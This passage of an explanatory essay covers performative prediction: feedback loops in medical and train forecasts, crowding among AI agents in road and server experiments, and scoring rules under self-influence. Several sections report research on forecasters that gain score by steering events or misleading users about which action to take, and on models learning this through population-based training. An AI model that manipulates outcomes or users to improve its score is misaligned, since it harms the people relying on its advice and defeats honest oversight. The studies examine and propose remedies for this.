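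Their main result assumes that a higher score leads to more intervention, that more intervention lowers the risk, and that both effects are smooth. Then, for patients with the same recorded facts, exactly one score equals the risk that remains after the intervention it prompts. If the risk responds weakly enough to the score, repeated updating converges to that score. If the risk responds too strongly, the scores end up alternating between two values, as the train forecasts did.

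Convergence can also harm patients. Suppose the risk is 40% without intervention, and staff lower the true risk by half a point for each percentage point of published risk. Successive versions of the score are 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and they settle at about 27%. If the hospital had kept the first version, only 20% of patients would have had the bad outcome. The final score is accurate, but staff intervene less because it is lower than the first. Liley and colleagues show that even when treatment is limited, the final score doesn't generally lead to the best use of it.

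Their simulation shows how this can mislead someone comparing models. A crude first model had an average error of 12.4 percentage points. A better type of model would have had an error of 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the first model's scores. After people acted on them, its error was 19.7 points, so a hospital might have rejected the better model. The simulation proves that this can happen, but not that it is common, because its interventions were extreme. The interventions lowered a risk factor by 1.4 standard deviations for high-risk patients and raised it by 1.8 for everyone else.

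Liley and colleagues suggest modelling the interventions explicitly or keeping a holdout group. They also describe adding a new score to the old one instead of replacing it. In the sepsis example, the first version would keep sending alerts, and the new figure of 25% would be the risk that remains after staff respond. Staff could then decide whether to do more. But the treatments accumulate with each update, and their cost has no upper limit.

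In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting developers update medical software if they monitored its performance. Critics object that monitoring would not necessarily protect patients, because the latest data can seem to justify an update that does harm.

### Finding out what caused the change

A model can lose accuracy because of outside changes, as when a hospital's patients become older, or because of its own effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* illustrates the second cause with a model that predicts readmissions and prompts follow-up care that prevents them. The right response depends on the cause. For example, a hospital might use a model to alert staff to patients at risk of shock, and later find that the risk has fallen from 40% to 25%. If a new drug lowered the risk for everybody, the hospital should retrain the model and may no longer need the alerts. If the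 alerts lowered the risk, a retrained model could stop issuing them even though they are still needed to keep it down.

Standard software for detecting changes in data can't tell these causes apart. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard that can. For some cases, it replaces the model's predictions with labels assigned in a fixed pattern. For example, cases with a low value of some feature might get one label and those with a high value another, with the labels swapping after every 1,000 cases. If a type of case becomes more common only while it has a particular label, the prediction is probably causing the increase.

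In simulations, the method detected self-caused change more often when each label stayed in place longer and the predictions had a stronger influence. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no self-caused change, far above the 1% statistical threshold, though Gower-Winter and colleagues call the false-alarm rates promising.

CheckerBoard also requires assigning predictions without regard to the evidence. A video service might accept that for a small share of its recommendations, but a hospital can't label healthy patients as high-risk as a test. The method tests for changes in which cases arrive. A sepsis alert mainly changes what happens to patients after they arrive, so a holdout group suits it better. If 40% of similar patients without alerts still go into shock, the alerts explain the fall to 25%.

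### Learning how people will react

A developer who knew the distribution map could calculate the effect of a new model before deploying it. For the two trains, two days of data are enough to estimate the map if the operator assumes a straight-line response. With the stronger reaction, a forecast of 700 produces a load of 400, and a forecast of 400 produces a load of 850. The load therefore falls by 1.5 passengers for each passenger added to the forecast. From this, the operator can calculate the correct forecast, 580, and publish it on the third day. If it had retrained on the same two counts instead, it would have published 850.

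Real counts also vary for other reasons, and the response may not be linear. A model with many parameters has far more possible versions to try. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that makes small random changes to the deployed model and measures how the data change. It can approach the optimal model, not just a stable one, but its guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. It also requires the performative risk to be convex, which strong reactions can prevent.

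The number of deployments often limits retraining more than the amount of data does. Farina and Perdomo note that a social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture of models in roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error. It requires no assumption about how people react, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when $\varepsilon$ is small.

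That is a large improvement on earlier methods, but it still requires many deployments. Leaving out constants, a model with 100 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01 would need around 500 deployments. At three a month, this would take more than ten years, and people's reactions would probably change in the meantime.

If the ratio in the retraining theorem is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters. For example, if one train passenger switches for every passenger added to the forecast, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 700 and 500, but a forecast of 600, their average, is correct.

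Researchers have tested little of this in live services. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated how borrowers would react. Gower-Winter and colleagues used artificial data and three datasets to which they had added artificial feedback. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. Such a record would cover only the models deployed. Collecting it could be expensive or unethical, and could take years where outcomes such as loan defaults are slow to appear.

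A crowding display would be one of the easier places to start, because the forecast is a single number and the result appears within minutes. An operator could randomly vary the displayed number within its usual margin of error, which would not mislead passengers, and measure their response with the train's load sensors.

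## AI advisers that many people follow

A conversational AI can forecast an event, recommend a response and argue for that response in one answer. Someone who asks whether a bank is safe might get a probability that it will fail, a suggestion to move their savings and reasons for doing so. A crowding display only forecasts, while a navigation app forecasts and recommends.

Advice like this can change outcomes in three ways. One user may act on it, many users may get similar advice and act on it together, or its effects may enter the data that developers use to train later models. The most direct measurements concern the second, but they come from experiments in which AI agents made the choices themselves, so applying the results to people who consult a chatbot requires an inference.

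### One user acts on the advice

Suppose a chatbot tells a job seeker that she has a 5% chance of getting a job, when her chance would be 30% if she applied. If the forecast stops her from applying, she won't get the job, and no evidence will contradict the forecast. It is self-fulfilling, like a poor prognosis that leads doctors to withdraw treatment. A correct warning that a caller is about to steal a user's savings is self-defeating, because a user who believes it will hang up and prevent the theft.

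Hospitals and universities provide measured examples of this route, though none involve chatbots. In the SCREEN trial, visible sepsis alerts roughly doubled the share of patients who received fluids, while the German university's dropout emails had no significant effect on average. These cases are a poor guide to the size of a chatbot's effect because a chatbot, unlike an alert, can respond to a user's doubts. A chatbot's provider also may never find out what the user did next.

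### Many users receive similar advice

Giving users similar advice causes problems when they compete for something scarce, such as road space or appointments. Competing navigation services already recommend routes that overlap by about three-quarters.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gave everybody a 60-minute trip. Each copy saw its own recent travel times and, in three of the four conditions, a message sent to all 50.

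| Message to every agent | Average trip in a typical run |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| The previous travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of the road that had been less crowded | 64 minutes |
| That name, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads in every round, so the traffic jam moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road and left the other nearly empty. The warning was self-defeating because the agents avoided the road they were told others would fill. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching while the others stayed, but few switched, even after 100 rounds.

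By contrast, twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split, whether they saw travel times or the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people. If those agents had been choosing roads for human owners, the owners would have done better to choose for themselves.

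The near-total jam may be specific to this small model. Claude and Gemini models also became less likely to take the recommended road after the warning, but they didn't converge on one road. Neither did the GPT model when it could reason at length first. Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the rest saw travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did.

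Correct evidence can also cause crowding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a test with two simulated servers. One server could complete six jobs per round and the other two, and each of 16 agents had one job. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten agents it rejected all moved to the smaller server in the next round, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to the larger one.

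In another test, the larger server had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. The researchers gave the nine agents with unfinished jobs a record showing that it worked again. Every agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 then chose the larger server. Six jobs succeeded and the smaller server stood idle, although the two servers together could have completed eight. The record still cut the share of missed deadlines from about 30% to 19%. Agents on all five models in the study left some capacity unused after receiving the record.

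The researchers reduced the waste by giving each agent in a group a different number, with no instruction about how to use it. Groups of agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then spread out and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. A chatbot could similarly send different users to different places, like the navigation app that divides its users between two bridges.

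Advisers that can see one another's advice may become more alike. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes AI agents that saw what other agents were currently recommending. Their recommendations moved further from independent judgement than people's choices had in a 2006 music-download experiment. By a standard statistical measure, the shift was about nine times as large as people's under weak social influence, and four times as large under strong influence. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Models that reasoned before answering shifted less than those that didn't.

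In all these experiments, the agents' choices took effect directly. A person can ignore a chatbot's advice or know a better road, so crowding among its users would depend on how many followed the advice.

### A separate agent for each user

Some people already let an AI agent act for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

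| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients seeking places at a full clinic | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
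| Friends sharing a food order, table or trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice the teams' rate | Lower for every model tested |

Agents that couldn't communicate did worst with the computing budget, reaching 7% of the best value. At the clinic, where all agents could read shared notes and the calendar, agents that couldn't send messages often did as well as those that could, or better.

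The failures had little to do with identical choices. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With the shared orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the order before reading the message.

Specific fixes worked well. Extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate at the clinic to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. The researchers also reran shared-order cases that Opus 5 had failed. With a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

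*Worse Together* is good evidence that agents can waste a shared resource even when each user's request is easy to fulfil, but it doesn't test advice to people. A chatbot that advises thousands of users in separate conversations resembles the paper's agents that couldn't communicate, except that its users can talk to each other.

### Advice that returns as training data

A chatbot retrained on the effects of its own advice could reinforce that advice, as the ECMO model did when the hospital retrained it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* cites work showing that the effects of such feedback loops may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

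A chatbot's recommendations could feed back into later models through the reviews its users write. Suppose two restaurants are equally good, but one has slightly more reviews and a chatbot recommends it. If 400 of 1,000 diners follow the advice and the rest split evenly, that restaurant gets 700 customers and the other gets 300. If one customer in ten posts a review, the next model will have 70 new reviews of the first restaurant and 30 of the second to draw on. It may then recommend the first more confidently, although neither has improved.

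The example is an inference from how such loops work in other models. Measuring the effect in a real chatbot would require knowing which reviewers had followed its advice, and reviews rarely include that information.

### Accurate forecasts that leave people worse off

A shared adviser can do harm even if its forecasts come true. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which people can pay to prevent a common disaster.

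Suppose each of ten people has $100 and can contribute $20 to a flood barrier. If at least five contribute, the barrier holds. Otherwise, there is a 40% chance of a flood that costs each person $100. A self-interested person contributes only if exactly four others will, because their contribution changes the result only in that case. An adviser forecasts who will contribute, and everyone believes the forecast.

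| Forecast number of contributors | Actual number | Average amount left per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $60 |
| 4 | 6 | $88 |
| 5 | 5 | $90 |
| 7 | 0 | $60 |

The forecasts of 0 and 5 both come true, so training an adviser only for accuracy does not favour 5, the better one. Retraining usually leads to 0. If the first forecast is 7, everyone thinks the barrier is safe without them and nobody contributes. The adviser then forecasts 0, which stays correct. If the first forecast is 4, the six people it left out all contribute, so the next forecast is 6 and nobody contributes. Góis and colleagues prove that, for a random first forecast in a large group, this process almost always ends with no contributors.

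In other cases, the only accurate forecast is of a bad outcome. Suppose three people live in a row of houses, one in each, and a house is safe only if at least two-thirds of the people in it and next door contribute. All three houses are safe if everyone contributes. But the person in the middle is safe as long as both neighbours contribute, so if they believe a forecast that everyone will contribute, they have no reason to do so themselves. That forecast fails, and the only one that comes true is that nobody contributes.

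In further simulations, networks of 20 people trusted the forecasts less after mistakes. A model trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless very few contributors were needed. A model trained for the group's welfare led to more cooperation, but its forecasts were less accurate. The simulated people calculated their own best response, and the welfare model had access to their decision rule. The results therefore show that accuracy and welfare can conflict, but not how often they do among real users.

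### Why a forecast of a bank run can score better

A forecaster that accounts for its own influence may also have a reason to choose the worse outcome. Suppose an adviser that many depositors follow can publish either of two consistent forecasts. If it publishes a 10% chance of a bank run, few people withdraw their money and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 95%, many withdraw it and the chance is 95%.

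The adviser's penalty is its squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected penalties are:

$$0.10 \times 0.9^2 + 0.90 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09 \qquad\quad 0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475$$

An adviser that minimises its expected penalty would therefore predict the run. Both forecasts are honest, since each matches the probability that results from publishing it. The 95% forecast has the lower expected penalty only because it makes the outcome more certain. Any such forecast of $p$ has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

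The incentive can also produce false forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* has a bank-run example in which the consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasting 10% or 90% gives the adviser an expected penalty of 0.09. But by the paper's formula, the adviser would do best by forecasting 100%, which would raise the true chance of a run to 94.6% and reduce the expected penalty to 0.054.

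Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true belief, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when it does:

- For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is consistent and a false one scores better.
- If a smooth response function is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that isn't at an extreme is almost never consistent.
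- For yes-or-no events, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rule would punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others.
- With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can do this.

Even if each percentage point of the forecast moves the true probability by only 0.2 points, the forecast with the best squared-error score can be off by 10 points. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

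### Whether training creates this incentive

These proofs concern a forecaster that chooses whichever forecast it expects to score best. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such a forecaster, because it fits a model to existing records, and the model's predictions can't affect whether a bank run in those records happened.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could still come to exploit its influence. It might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep using the models that score best, so that selection favours those that steer events. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it could recognise its influence. Developers might also adopt a training method that isn't based on small corrections to past errors.

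In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested selection with very small models. In one test, a model predicted two random quantities that both averaged zero, so the best honest forecast for each was zero. But if the model forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next step.

With ordinary training, the models forecast values of about zero and did not learn the trick of accepting an error now to make smaller errors later. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the trick, because copies that used it predicted better later and so were less likely to be replaced. The goal was still to predict accurately, and only the training method had changed.

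Researchers simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed their audience faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

Moving the copies between separate simulated worlds nearly removed the problem in the small tests, because another copy then benefited from each manipulation. This method did not work well for the simulated news service.

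Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into these worlds, so the results can't show whether a current chatbot steers events to improve its score. But the results give developers a reason to check more than the stated goal. The researchers also note that a system trained on human ratings could raise its ratings by changing what people want.

### Proposed remedies

#### Forecasts for each possible action

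An adviser can give a separate forecast for each action the user might take, as Zezulka and Genin recommend for public agencies. Each forecast then applies only if the user takes that action, so the adviser can't make it come true by influencing the user's choice. But Hudson explains that an adviser can still gain by misleading the user about which action to take.

Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B 25%. With honest forecasts, the user chooses A, and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If the adviser says that A has only a 20% chance, the user chooses B. The adviser's expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because the forecast for B is correct and nobody tests the false claim about A. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is a single adviser and the user always picks the option that looks best.

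The actions also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how lunch at a restaurant would turn out. If the forecast is a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Specifying the action is even harder in a bank run, because it consists of what thousands of depositors do. Góis and colleagues warn that people may find a message with several scenarios too complicated and ignore it.

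#### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes asking at least two advisers and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. Steering the user towards a predictable option then gives an adviser no advantage, because it makes the other advisers' forecasts easier too.

In the example of the two plans, suppose both advisers put plan A's chance at 20% when it is really 50%, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one adviser changes its forecast to 50%, the user chooses A. The honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest adviser does better. Hudson proves that with this direct competition, the user always chooses the best option in equilibrium. Without it, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes and advisers alike can guarantee this.

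Hudson's experiment used small models, eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Competition prevented models from learning to manipulate the user and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities, which real advisers don't. Ordinary competition between companies isn't enough, because they compete for customers and revenue. Even if advisers were perfectly honest about each plan, a million users could still choose the same one.

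#### Scoring forecasts that nobody has acted on

Another proposal is to make an AI predict what would happen if its forecasts had no influence. A developer could withhold a random tenth of the forecasts and score the AI only on those. The AI couldn't raise its score by causing a bank run, because no depositor would have read the scored forecasts.

This removes the incentive, but the published forecasts could be wrong, like a train forecast based on mornings without a display. It may also be hard to withhold a popular chatbot's forecast about a public event, because the chatbot could give the same forecast to thousands of other people.

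#### Disclosing expected reactions

An adviser could tell users how it expects others to react. In the road experiment, which tested a version of this, the extra sentence about other drivers added about 30 minutes to the average trip when all the drivers were GPT agents, but groups of people who saw it stayed close to an even split. A provider would therefore have to test a disclosure on the people or agents who will receive it.

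Disclosure also depends on the provider's honesty. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that an institution can reduce its own errors by showing people one model and using another.

In the earlier loan example, the best single model published default risks of 83% and 17% and had an average squared error of 0.183. If the lender instead published risks of 100% and 0%, the actual default rates would move to 80% and 20%. By privately using those correct rates, the lender would reduce its error to 0.16, but more of the high-risk borrowers would default. The researchers also studied institutions that limit their own deception to protect their reputation. They concluded that these limits don't protect users enough and called for regulation.

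#### Testing whole populations

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing AI agents in groups, treating each message as an intervention and reporting who ends up worse off. To detect crowding, a provider would need to switch its advice for a whole city at once, as Google did with its routing.

Such trials are the most convincing of these remedies for crowding, because they measure how people react. They are practical where the result appears quickly and someone records it, as with roads or clinic appointments. They are much harder to run for advice about careers or savings, and no provider could ethically test which forecasts cause bank runs.

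### The case for changing outcomes

Advice is supposed to change what happens. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision. The system works well when its predictions don't come true, and removing its influence would defeat its purpose.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* summarises two views that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes. On the appraisal view, a model's influence can be a benefit, and people should consider it when they evaluate the model. On the mitigation view, developers should predict people's reactions and adjust the model so that its forecasts remain accurate. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because the first lets values shape models in ways that could damage their credibility, and the second can give up real benefits.

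It helps to judge an adviser's recommendations and its probabilities by different standards. A recommendation to leave money in the bank is good if it serves depositors. A stated probability of a bank run should match what the adviser expects to happen after people have read it, or they will have no reason to believe the next one. When forecasts of 10% and 95% would both be accurate once published, the adviser still has to choose between them. Choosing 10% because it makes a run less likely is as honest as choosing 95% because it would get a better accuracy score, and it is much better for depositors. But it means the provider is making a decision that affects people who never asked for its advice.

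### How far a provider can steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms:

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(b_i,\,b_i^{f})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users and $f$ is a change the company could make. For user $i$, $b_i$ is their current behaviour, $b_i^{f}$ is what it would be after that change, and $d$ measures the difference between the two. The formula averages the difference over all users and takes the largest average that any change could produce.

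Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot which electricity supplier to use. If a different recommendation would lead 300 of them to choose another supplier, and each changed choice counts as 1, the chatbot's performative power is at least 0.3. It could be higher, because another change might move more people. An investigator can therefore find a minimum by testing one change, without knowing the business model or goals of the company that runs the chatbot.

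Hardt and colleagues use existing research on search advertisements to estimate such a minimum. An advertisement's position changed clicks by 4.8 per 1,000 views, or 21% of the baseline. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a randomised experiment that uses a browser extension to measure the power of search engines. A similar test of a chatbot would have to record what people did after reading its answer, and a decision to change jobs is harder to observe than a click.

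Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can gain little accuracy by steering people, so it does nearly as well by learning from existing data. In their model of a market, a monopoly that tailors its decisions to each person has the most power, and competition between two companies with identical services can reduce that power to zero.

Competing AI advisers can still cause crowding. Suppose ten chatbots each advise a tenth of a city's drivers, and all recommend the same bridge. Each has little performative power, because changing its advice could move at most a tenth of the traffic, but together they can congest the bridge.
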